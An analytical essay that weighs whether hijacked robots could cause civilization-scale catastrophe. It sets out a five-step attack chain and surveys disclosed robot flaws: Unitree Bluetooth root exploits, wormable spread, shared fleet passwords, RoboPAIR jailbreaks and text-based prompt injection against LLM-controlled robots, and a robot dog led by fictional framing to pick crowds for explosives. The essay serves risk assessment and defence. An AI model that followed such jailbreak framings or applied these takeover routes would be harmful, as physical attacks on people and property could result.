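# From a hackable robot to a civilization-scale catastrophe: the steps an attack would need

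## The five steps and how to judge a chain of them

A robot is a computer that can move things, and it shares the weaknesses of other computers. Many robots now on sale receive software updates from their manufacturer over a network. An attacker who controls a robot's software can make it do anything its motors allow. Some analysts of national security and AI safety ask whether an attacker, human or AI, could take over enough robots at once to threaten a whole society, or even civilization.

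The best-known version of the claim comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of widely used robots may be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In other words, a hostile state, or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control, might one day send instructions to robots already in homes, streets and factories, and the robots would carry them out.

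Getting from a software update to a catastrophe takes more than the phrase "a software update away" suggests. The attacker must complete five steps: initial compromise, spread to many units, persistence, evasion of shutdown, and harm so large that recovery fails. Such a sequence is called an attack chain, and on this route a failure at any step ends the attack.

### How a robot takes its orders

Inside a typical robot, a main computer reads the sensors, works out what the robot should do next and sends commands to smaller circuits that drive the motors. Full administrative control of that computer is called root access. Someone with root access can view the camera feed, replace the robot's programs and send any command that the motor circuits accept. Some limits are built into the hardware, so root access doesn't remove them. A motor has a maximum torque whatever the software commands, and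 some makers wire the emergency stop to cut power to the motors independently of the main computer.

Orders reach the robot over radio links. Owners often use Bluetooth, which works over short distances, to set up a new robot from a phone. Wi-Fi or a mobile-phone connection joins the robot to the internet, and most drones also have a link to a handheld controller. Each link is a possible way in, and its range limits who can try it. An attacker using Bluetooth has to be near the robot or control another device near it.

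Robots receive commands and updates over the internet through the fleet cloud, which consists of servers run by the maker or operator. When someone at the office uses a phone to start a robot vacuum cleaner at home, the command usually goes to one of these servers, which forwards it to the robot. A fleet here means all the robots that share a model, a software base or a controlling cloud service. The fleet cloud is built to command many robots at once, which makes it convenient for the maker and would make it valuable to an attacker.

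A vulnerability is an error in design, code or configuration that lets someone do something the builders didn't mean to allow. A robot that accepts commands without checking who sent them has one. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the error. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and an exploit stops working on machines whose owners have installed the fix. Talk of a "software update" can refer to two different attacks. In one, the attacker finds a flaw that many robots share and uses it on each of them. In the other, the attacker takes over the channel that delivers updates. This works even if the robots have no flaw of their own, because they install what the maker's server sends.

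### Why the route needs all five

Initial compromise means gaining control of one robot, or of one system that commands robots. Without it, the attacker has only the robots he bought or built. A state that manufactures its own armed robots is also dangerous, but that danger doesn't depend on hacking or on a shared security flaw.

A single hijacked robot can hurt only the people within its reach. The claim is about society as a whole, so control has to spread from that robot to a large part of a fleet, or to several fleets. A shared flaw or a fleet cloud matters here because, if the attacker had to hijack each robot separately, a million robots would take about a million times the effort of one.

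Persistence means keeping control of the robots through restarts, updates, resets and discovery. An attack on this scale does not stay secret once the robots begin to act. Makers issue fixes, operators wipe machines and reinstall clean software, and if the attacker loses control at that point, the attack ends. The attacker therefore needs to keep control for as long as the harm takes to carry out. Some damage takes an hour, but wearing down a country's food or power supply takes weeks or more, against defenders who by then know what they face.

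Persistence is different from evading shutdown. Persistence concerns whose software runs on the robot, while shutdown covers any way of stopping the machine, whether by an emergency stop, a remote command, loss of power or network, or physical force. A robot with a flat battery may still carry the attacker's code but can't run it. The attacker therefore has to keep the robots moving as well as compromised, and the defender has options that require no computer skill, such as locking a door.

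The last step is harm. The robots must kill or destroy on an enormous scale, and the survivors must then fail to rebuild. These two parts need separate arguments because someone could accept the first and reject the second.

The steps are in logical order, but they can overlap in time. An attacker who takes over a fleet cloud may complete compromise and spread within the same minute, and robots may be doing harm while people are still trying to switch them off. Other routes to disaster exist. For example, with little or no spread, a few hijacked robots in a hazardous industrial plant might cause a release that kills far more people than the robots do. An analyst would need a different chain, with different barriers, to estimate how likely that is.

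### Three sizes of disaster

Writers on this subject use "catastrophic" for events that differ in size by a factor of many thousands. Three sizes need separate names.

In emergency medicine, a mass-casualty event usually means one that produces more casualties than local services can treat. That may be dozens of people or many thousands.

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a few years, or damage of comparable scale. The threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked subject specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) how likely various causes were to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would do this by any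 route before 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI specialist put it at about 12%.

Recovery failure is the permanent loss of the ability to rebuild a functioning civilization after a catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's people would not necessarily cause it, because nine-tenths would still be alive.

Vermeer and colleagues include "multiple mass-casualty events" under catastrophic damage in their table of threats by severity. That usage is reasonable in national security, but it covers far smaller losses than the tournament's definition. It would take about 800,000 attacks, each killing a thousand people, to kill a tenth of humanity. Evidence that hijacked robots could cause mass-casualty events therefore does not by itself show that they could cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make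 the same distinction between severe disaster and failed recovery, and argue that each link in such a chain needs its own argument.

### How many robots there are

An attack can't spread to more robots than exist. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, a record 5 million industrial robots were at work in factories in 2025, after a year in which factories installed more than 600,000. Most are arms, and most are fixed in one place.

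Household machines are far more numerous. The market research firm IDC counted 32.72 million cleaning robots shipped in 2025 (*Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025*, 2026). Vacuums were the largest segment, and the rest included mowers and window cleaners. In the second quarter of 2026, 7.885 million robot vacuums shipped, about 70% of all home cleaning robots, according to IDC figures reported by the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%*, 2026).

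Most scenarios feature humanoids, but there are few of them. About 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were sold in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots of other and mixed kinds, mainly transport, hospitality and cleaning machines. IFR's service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not meant to cover the whole industry. The humanoid count also excludes consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, and many of the humanoids it includes went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data.

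Humanoid robot shipments are growing fast, but estimates of them differ. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research put shipments at over 22,000, as reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, while Smart Analytics Global put them at roughly 19,100, as reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Forecasts for the full year range from just over 50,000 (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America), and those for 2030 range from half a million (Smart Analytics Global) to 1.2 million (Bank of America).

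Counts of drones and robotaxis are less complete and older. The US Federal Aviation Administration had about 790,000 drones registered in October 2024, which excludes the lightest hobby drones and drones in other countries. Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, and Chinese operators have their own fleets. Both figures have probably grown since.

| Type | Count | What the count measures | Source |
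|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, mostly arms | 5 million | In operation worldwide, 2025 | IFR |
| Home cleaning robots of all kinds | 32.7 million | Shipped worldwide in 2025 | IDC |
| Robot vacuums alone | 7.9 million | Shipped worldwide, April to June 2026 | IDC, in 每日经济新闻 |
| Drones | about 790,000 | On the US register, October 2024 | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Robotaxis | about 3,000 | One US operator, December 2025 | Waymo |
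| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | Sold worldwide in 2025, commercial and professional use | IFR |
| Humanoids, wider definitions | 19,100 to 22,000 | Shipped worldwide, January to June 2026 | WAM, The Standard |

The rows in this column can't be meaningfully added together, because some count machines in use, others count a year's or a quarter's sales, and the definitions overlap. They are still good enough for orders of magnitude. The robots that number in the tens of millions are small machines that roll across floors. Robots with hands and legs number in the tens of thousands, and IFR notes that most of their current uses are specialized and often need a remote human operator. The "millions" in RAND's sentence are therefore real, but most of the general-purpose robots that make it alarming have yet to be built. A single flaw also exposes only one fleet, usually a fraction of the machines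 in a row, unless the flaw is in a component that several makers use.

### Multiplying the steps

If all five steps must succeed, the chance of the outcome is the product of their chances, provided that each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have already succeeded:

P(outcome) = P(compromise) × P(spread, given compromise) × P(persistence, given both) × P(evasion of shutdown, given all three) × P(harm without recovery, given all four)

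The last factor is the chance of mass harm multiplied by the chance that recovery fails once the harm has happened. An analyst who cares about catastrophe, whether or not recovery follows, leaves out the chance that recovery fails.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "given", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of attackers are weak and the rest are strong.

| Step | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Average over all attackers | Average over attackers who got this far |
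|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.522 |
| Persistence | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Evasion of shutdown | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.309 |
| Harm without recovery | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0145 | 0.054 |
| Product | 0.00027 | about 0.05 | about 0.0005 | about 0.0028 |

A weak attacker succeeds about once in 3,700 tries and a strong one about once in 20. If 95% of attackers are weak and 5% are strong, an attacker drawn at random succeeds with a chance of 0.95 × 0.00027 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0028. An analyst who doesn't know about the two kinds of attacker could find the correct average chance across all attackers for each of the five steps, multiply the averages, and get about 0.0005, which is too low by a factor of more than five.

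The analyst's error was to use the average over all attackers who start, 0.0145, for the last step instead of the average over those who get through the earlier steps, 0.054. A capable attacker is more likely to succeed at every step, so the attackers who get through the early steps are more capable on average than those who started. In this example, strong attackers are 5% of those who start, about 22% of those still in control after discovery, and nearly half of those who also keep their robots running. They account for about nine-tenths of the total risk, so the risk depends mostly on how many strong attackers there are and how capable they are, which a table of averages doesn't show.

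Defenders produce the same effect, because a maker who leaves a simple flaw in the robot's radio link may well have neglected the update system and the emergency stop too. An early success for the attacker is therefore a sign that the later barriers are also weak.

A probability is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per attempt, per year or per century. The product above is the chance that a single serious attempt succeeds. A hundred independent attempts at 0.0028 each would give about a 24% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since both defenders and attackers learn from failures, and nobody knows how many serious attempts to expect.

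### Can a long chain mislead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thinks this style of estimate is suspect and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that if you describe any event as a long series of stages and give each one a modest-sounding probability, the product will be tiny whether or not the event is unlikely. He identifies three mistakes. People fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, as in the example above. They avoid probabilities close to 1, even for stages that deserve them. And they list the stages of one route and forget that the event could happen in other ways.

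His stock example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One missed forecast proves little, since 2% events do happen, but the reasoning was faulty because a candidate who has survived the first three stages has better than even odds at the fourth.

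Reluctance to assign high probabilities causes larger errors when the chain is divided into more steps. Suppose the true probability of compromise is 0.9, and an analyst divides it into finding a robot, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. Each part would need a probability of about 0.97 for the product to stay at 0.9. If the analyst cautiously assigns 0.8 to each, the product is 0.51, and adding detail has nearly halved the estimated risk. This is one reason to stop at five steps.

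But leaving steps out makes the estimate too high, because a step that nobody examines is in effect given a probability of 1. A fast-moving story can easily omit persistence and shutdown, which raises the weak attacker's probability from 0.00027 to 0.0045, about seventeen times higher. Adding detail doesn't reliably make readers more cautious either. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. Stories about hijacked robots are vivid, and a vivid path makes an outcome easier to believe.

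Both complaints are fair, but neither is a reason to give up on chains. Yudkowsky's is a reason to estimate each step for an attacker who has completed the earlier ones, to estimate strong and weak attackers separately, and to account for the other routes. The reply is a reason to write every step down. Neither complaint supplies data, though, and no one has a record of successes and failures for the late steps. The product of five guesses is no more reliable than the worst of them.

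A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If someone shows that one step has at most a 1% chance, even for a strong attacker who has completed every earlier step, then the whole route has at most a 1% chance, whatever the chances of the other steps. The chain is therefore more useful for finding the step that limits the risk than for computing the risk. Demonstrating an easy step, however well, barely changes the total. If the total is 0.05, raising the strong attacker's chance of compromise from 0.99 to 1 increases it only to about 0.0505, while raising the chance of the last step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it.

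### Argued, illustrated, assumed

Probabilities for most of these steps would be guesses, so it is often more honest to grade how an analysis treats each step, and three grades are enough.

A step is argued when the author gives reasons or evidence for it. For example, an author argues the shutdown step by explaining that a certain robot's stop command passes through the computer the attacker controls, and by testing this or citing someone who has. The evidence may be weak, or may cover one model out of hundreds, but a reader can check it and disagree with it.

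A step is illustrated when the author offers only an example or a story. A scenario in which the police arrive too late to stop a swarm of drones illustrates evading shutdown. It shows what the step would look like and perhaps that it is physically possible. It doesn't show how often the police would be too late, or what else might have grounded the drones before the police arrived.

A step is assumed when the author takes it for granted, typically in a subordinate clause. For example, an author might write "once the robots are under hostile control" and discuss casualties in the next sentence. The author has then implicitly given the spread, persistence and shutdown steps a probability of 1 each.

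The grades describe how a step is supported, not whether it is true. An assumed step may be correct. For example, one might reasonably assume that a determined attacker can break into some robot somewhere. An argued step may also turn out to be false when tested. Evidence also has to match the size of the claim. A demonstration on one robot supports initial compromise, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could compromise a million. Similarly, a careful account of how robots could cause a mass-casualty event counts as an argument for that step, but it leaves catastrophe illustrated at best and recovery failure assumed.

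## Initial compromise: taking control of one robot

An attacker first has to take control of one robot, or of one system that commands robots. Researchers have found three ways to do this: exploiting flaws in the software that handles radio, network and setup traffic, tricking the AI model that turns instructions into movement, and using access that the supplier built in for its own staff. Depending on the method, the attacker may have to be within radio range, have an account or buy a robot of the same model. The degree of control also varies, and an attacker who tricks the AI model can usually trigger only the actions that the model can command, which is less than root access would allow.

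### Flaws in radio, network and setup software

When an owner sets up a robot from a phone, the phone often sends the robot the Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. If the robot's setup program doesn't check the message's sender and contents, a stranger within range can send one too.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe such an error in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. The paper combines an audit by Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, with independent findings by Makris and Finisterre. The G1's setup program accepted text over Bluetooth without checking it, so an attacker could use it to run commands with root access. Unitree encrypted the messages, but with the same key for every unit. An attacker who bought one robot and extracted its key could therefore take control of any other G1 within Bluetooth range,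 without an account or password. The flaw, known as UniPwn, also affected Unitree's robot dogs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). In August 2026, another researcher published a new way to gain root access to the G1 over Bluetooth, named UniBLEed.

The audit also found that the G1 sent data to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. The data covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of its joints, and the programs it was running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot a trojan horse for surveillance, which their measurements don't fully support. They found programs that could stream sound and video, but their ten-minute recording of outgoing traffic didn't confirm that the robot had sent either.

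The same paper rates the G1's security architecture as the most mature seen in a commercial robot. That ranking deserves little weight. The comparison lists the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, which contradicts the paper's own discovery of a shared key. The paper also doesn't explain how it arrived at the industry average it compares the G1 with. If the ranking is even roughly right, though, many other robots are easier to break into than the G1.

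*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from the Chinese business outlet Yicai in December 2025. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist, on the command of DARKNAVY researcher Qu Shipei. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan said that the hacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

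The attack took a minute to run once it was prepared. That doesn't include the time spent finding the flaw, which varies. Xiao said his team needed only an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another Chinese maker.

Later that month the team spoke at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* reports that they found no encryption and only very weak authentication on the radio link between the G1 and its handheld remote. In a recorded demonstration they steered a G1 without ever having touched it or known its pairing password. This attack presumably gives a stranger the same control as the person holding the remote, which is less than root access. Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so the robots already sold will remain vulnerable.

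The researchers also spent two weeks reverse-engineering the protected program that controls the G1's movements, then changed it so that the robot punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. This shows what an attacker can do after taking control of the software, but it doesn't provide another way to take control. The researchers put sales of the G1 at over 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 20,000 humanoids that market researchers counted from all makers in the first half of 2026.

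Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted by Qiao, says Unitree left so much open because of who its customers are. About 80% of its four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and Unitree often shipped them with remote login and direct motor control switched on because developers want to tinker. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a mass-produced car. Unitree set up a security department only in the second half of 2025, and Yicai found that Deep Robotics and another maker, EngineAI, still had none.

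Factory robots have similar flaws but are on better-defended networks. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Claroty found one in the software of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people. It scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, because an attacker could take full control of the robot's computer without logging in. But the attacker would first have to reach that computer over the network. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, the vulnerable service also had to be switched on, and company firewalls normally block direct connections from the internet. An attacker would therefore need access from inside the factory's network, for example through an infected office computer. Universal Robots has released a fix, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting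 the flaw when the company disclosed it.

### Deceiving the AI model

Some robots now take spoken or written instructions in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the instruction into a plan and picks from actions the maker programmed. Newer designs called vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and words directly into movement. Developers train the underlying models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak.

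In an early experiment, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that automatically writes jailbreaks for robots (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024). One language model proposes a prompt and the robot's model answers it. Another model scores how harmful the answer is, and another checks whether the robot could execute it. The scores go back to the first model, which tries again, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, an older program for chatbots, lacked the execution check and often produced stories or calls to functions that the robot didn't have.

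The researchers attacked three systems, with a different level of access to each. Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia, is open source, so they could inspect all of it (a white-box attack). The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, to which they had connected OpenAI's GPT-4o as a planner. They knew its design and its standing instructions but couldn't change the parts of the robot that don't use AI (gray box). With the Go2, a robot dog from Unitree that used GPT-3.5, they could only speak to the robot and see what it did (black box). They tried to make each system perform seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or driving through a red light, with five attempts per action.

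| System | Access | Direct request | Repeat request with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Partial | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Voice only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The second-to-last column is more worrying than the perfect scores in the last one, which got the attention. After a refusal, the researchers asked for the same movements again but left out the details that made them harmful. This worked almost every time, without any clever program. Walking forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous if someone is in the way, and the wording of the request doesn't show whether anyone is there.

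The three rows show different degrees of control. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car moved. The Jackal and the Go2 did act, but Robey and colleagues note that their attacks on these two required physical access to the robots. An attacker with that access has already got past the locks, and the jailbreak only removes the robot's refusals. The control was also limited to functions that the maker had provided, though that limit can be weak. One of the Go2's functions turns off obstacle avoidance, and once the researchers had used it, the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it.

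GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models now, so those percentages are dated. Newer research has mainly found more ways to mislead a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a set of voice attacks called BadRobot, which used 230 malicious requests and worked on three well-known research systems for controlling robots. The survey also cites evidence that text jailbreaks can make commonly used VLAs perform any action in their range, and that the effect often lasts beyond a single movement.

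An attacker may be able to hijack a robot without speaking to it, just by placing text where its camera will see it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a method for doing this, called CHAI. It uses generative AI to choose the words most likely to work, then adjusts their size, color and position. The researchers built attacks in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish.

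Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, writes in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that he and colleagues in the United States tested a range of AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots rejected plainly malicious commands but complied when the researchers presented the request as film dialogue. In one trial, a robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. Barez concludes that robots need safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

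These tests may not be new. Barez is a co-author of *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science Robotics* that calls for layered, context-aware guardrails. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, a University of Pennsylvania press release, describes the jailbreaks as research that the paper cites. The robot dog, the explosive and the film script also closely match the 2024 experiment. Barez's article probably retells the RoboPAIR results, and if so, it isn't independent confirmation of them.

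Developers can add a guardrail, a separate program that checks the request or the plan before the robot acts. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) cites earlier findings that ordinary text filters miss most jailbreaks aimed at LLM-controlled robots, partly because they look for suspicious keywords. Guardrails designed for robots do better. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares several of them against five kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o as the planner. The weakest let about 36% of the attacks end in a hazardous outcome, and most let fewer than 30%. RoboSafe protected best but was also the slowest and least usable, so a maker has a commercial reason to choose something weaker. A failure rate of 30% is a large improvement, but it won't stop an attacker who can keep trying.

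Deceiving a robot's AI model can also give an attacker root access if the maker has given the model too much authority. DARKNAVY's researchers found that the model on the G1 could run system commands as an administrator, and they used spoken sentences to make it do so. Unitree could fix this by restricting the model's permissions, though the model would be just as easy to fool. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu), the abstract for the Hamburg talk, claims that a further flaw in Unitree's cloud service extended this control to any Unitree robot connected to the internet. heise describes coordinating thousands of robots as theoretically possible, but the demonstrations it reports involved far fewer.

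### The supplier's own access

Manufacturers keep access to their robots so that their staff can diagnose faults and install updates. An attacker who obtains the staff's credentials can log in as they would, without exploiting any programming error.

Yarbo sells a robot lawnmower that weighs over 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and costs about $5,000. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Andreas Makris, who had also worked on the G1, discovered that every Yarbo mower had the same root password. Once he had broken into one mower and learned the password, he could control all the active ones. Owners couldn't protect themselves by changing the password, because each update restored the old one. Reporters from The Verge confirmed his claims by visiting owners he had located through their mowers.

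When Makris first contacted Yarbo, the company told him that it had deliberately built in the access so it could help customers quickly. That may well be true, and wanting a support channel is reasonable, but a separate password for each mower, or access that owners switch on when they need help, would serve the same purpose without exposing everyone else. By the time SlashGear reported the case, Yarbo had fixed some problems in its app but not yet the more serious ones in the mowers' own software.

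Sometimes a customer's ordinary account gives access to more robots than the maker intended. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that an engineer who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller accidentally gained access to about 6,700 others. A researcher also found that credentials from one Shark vacuum could be used to command another.

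An employee of the maker, or a government that can give the maker orders, already has this kind of access without having to buy a robot, stand near one or find a flaw. For example, the G1's permanent connection to outside servers also helps coordinate its software updates. The published cases above all come from outsiders who reported what they found, so they provide very little evidence of how well makers guard against misuse from within.

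### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarizes the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 255 records about robots specifically:

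- 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network, without a login and without any action by the user.
- 127 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgment. It stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proven such attacks.

The security company VicOne helped build the database. Researchers from its LAB R7 also run the group's hacking events, according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. VicOne has a commercial interest in the subject, but the database is open, so others can check the records.

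The 65.5% is a share of known flaws, not of robots. Each record counts once, however many robots the flaw affects. Researchers also tend to study robots that they can afford and are allowed to take apart, so a maker with many records may just have attracted more attention than its competitors. Undisclosed flaws don't appear in the records. The 128 records without a confirmed fix may include flaws that makers repaired without announcing it.

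The count also doesn't measure how many robots an attacker can reach. The Universal Robots flaw can be exploited over a network without a login, but a firewall normally blocks access. To measure exposure, Chen, Der and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, scanned every address in IPv4, the older and still widely used numbering system of the internet, for machines running ROS, a popular open-source framework for robot software.

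Some ways of gaining access to a robot may never appear in such a database. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), which presents an earlier catalogue, defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access. Yarbo initially replied that its shared password was not a mistake. A robot that obeys a misleading sign may be running the software its maker intended, and an employee who abuses his own login does not exploit a flaw.

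### How AI changes the cost of finding flaws

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much time and money the search takes skilled people. Laflamme and another researcher shared the cost of a Unitree Go2 and worked on it for seven days. They found two ways to run their own programs on the robot as an administrator, along with other flaws. The expense was modest, but both men knew what to look for. AI may make the most difference for people who lack that knowledge.

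IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent looked for security flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. IOActive, a security company that has studied robots since 2017, worked with Alias Robotics, which built the agent, called CAI. The agent had each product's name and access to it, but no documentation or earlier research. The team found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 meters away. On the lawnmower, the agent found credentials that the whole fleet shared, used them to reach the maker's server, listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could command any of them.

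The test doesn't fully support IOActive's conclusion that the barrier of specialist knowledge "no longer exists" and that work which once took weeks now takes hours. People guided the agent throughout and stepped in when it reached the makers' cloud systems, and IOActive gives no figures for a comparable group working on the same robots without AI. The robots were also easy targets. IOActive emphasizes that the flaws weren't subtle and that all three products lacked basic protections such as authentication. Both companies also sell or develop security services and tools, so they benefit commercially from frightening results. Still, the agent did much of the analysis and got from one mower to the maker's server, and a less experienced attacker could run the same software because it is free.

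Evidence from outside robotics suggests that AI can also find harder flaws. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published results on its Claude models' ability to find logic bugs, errors that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. A robot that accepts a command from the wrong person has such a bug. Older automated tools are poor at finding them. Given a body of code and no hints, Claude found 11 of 21 already known bugs, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. It also found new ones, including a flaw in Apple's macOS that let any local user gain root access and more than a hundred errors in one component of Linux, the operating system on which many robots run.

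However, none of the software that Anthropic named was written for a robot, and robot makers often hide their code. DARKNAVY needed two weeks to get through the protection on the G1's motion program. It is unclear how much faster an AI model would have done it.

AI agents also broke into real organizations in 2026, according to disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about security tests that went wrong.

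Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, and Apple has already fixed the macOS flaw. But the tools only help if makers repair the flaws they find. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. If makers leave half of the known robot flaws open, making flaws easier to find will help attackers more than it helps owners.

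### Which robots an attacker can take over

Strong evidence supports the argument that an attacker could take control of a robot sold to consumers or researchers. Several teams working separately have taken over Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs, and others have done the same with vacuums and lawnmowers from several makers. A capable attacker who targets one of these products will probably succeed.

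The evidence that attackers could take over other kinds of robot is less complete. Factory arms have serious security flaws, but an attacker usually needs to be inside the company's network first. Researchers have found a control page without a login on the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, although they had to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi to reach it. None of the takeovers above involved a robotaxi or a flying drone, and getting a self-driving model to produce a dangerous plan falls far short of hijacking a car. Some makers also take more care with security. DARKNAVY's researchers contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which has published detailed security plans for its robot dog, Spot.

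Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who were looking for flaws to report. Modern Robotics & A.I., for instance, knew of no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. So the research shows that someone could take over these robots, but it is much weaker evidence of how often anyone with hostile intent has tried.

Most of the robots that are easiest to take over are vacuums. Humanoids that can throw a punch would make a more dangerous fleet, but there are still few of them.

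## Spread: from one robot to many

Researchers have partly demonstrated two ways an attacker who controls one robot could gain control of many. The infected robot can attack robots near it, which then attack others, as a computer worm does. How far the infection spreads depends on how many vulnerable robots come close to one another. The attacker can also send commands through the fleet cloud to the robots connected to it, within the limits of what the maker's servers allow a stranger to do.

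### Robots that infect other robots

Security researchers call a flaw wormable if a machine infected through it can infect others without any human action. Makris and Finisterre used the word for UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots that they published on 20 September 2025. They said an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. IEEE Spectrum lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, all four models have the flaw because Unitree bases the firmware (built-in software) of all its robots on the same code.

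Makris also told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant a program that starts up with the robot and blocks new firmware without the owner knowing. That would make an outbreak harder to end, because makers normally stop outbreaks by updating the machines. But the demonstration he and Finisterre published only reboots a robot. A separate advisory, also titled *CVE-2025-35027*, rates exploitation of the flaw as "PoC" (proof of concept).

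The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers made their findings public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners "in the near future". In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He added that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly, which few robot dog owners can do.

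Olivier Laflamme, who had also found flaws in the Go2, published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. He spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), a nearby stranger could ask the robot for its secret key over Bluetooth and receive it encrypted. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and a further programming error to gain root access. An infected G1 could then repeat the attack on another G1 in range.

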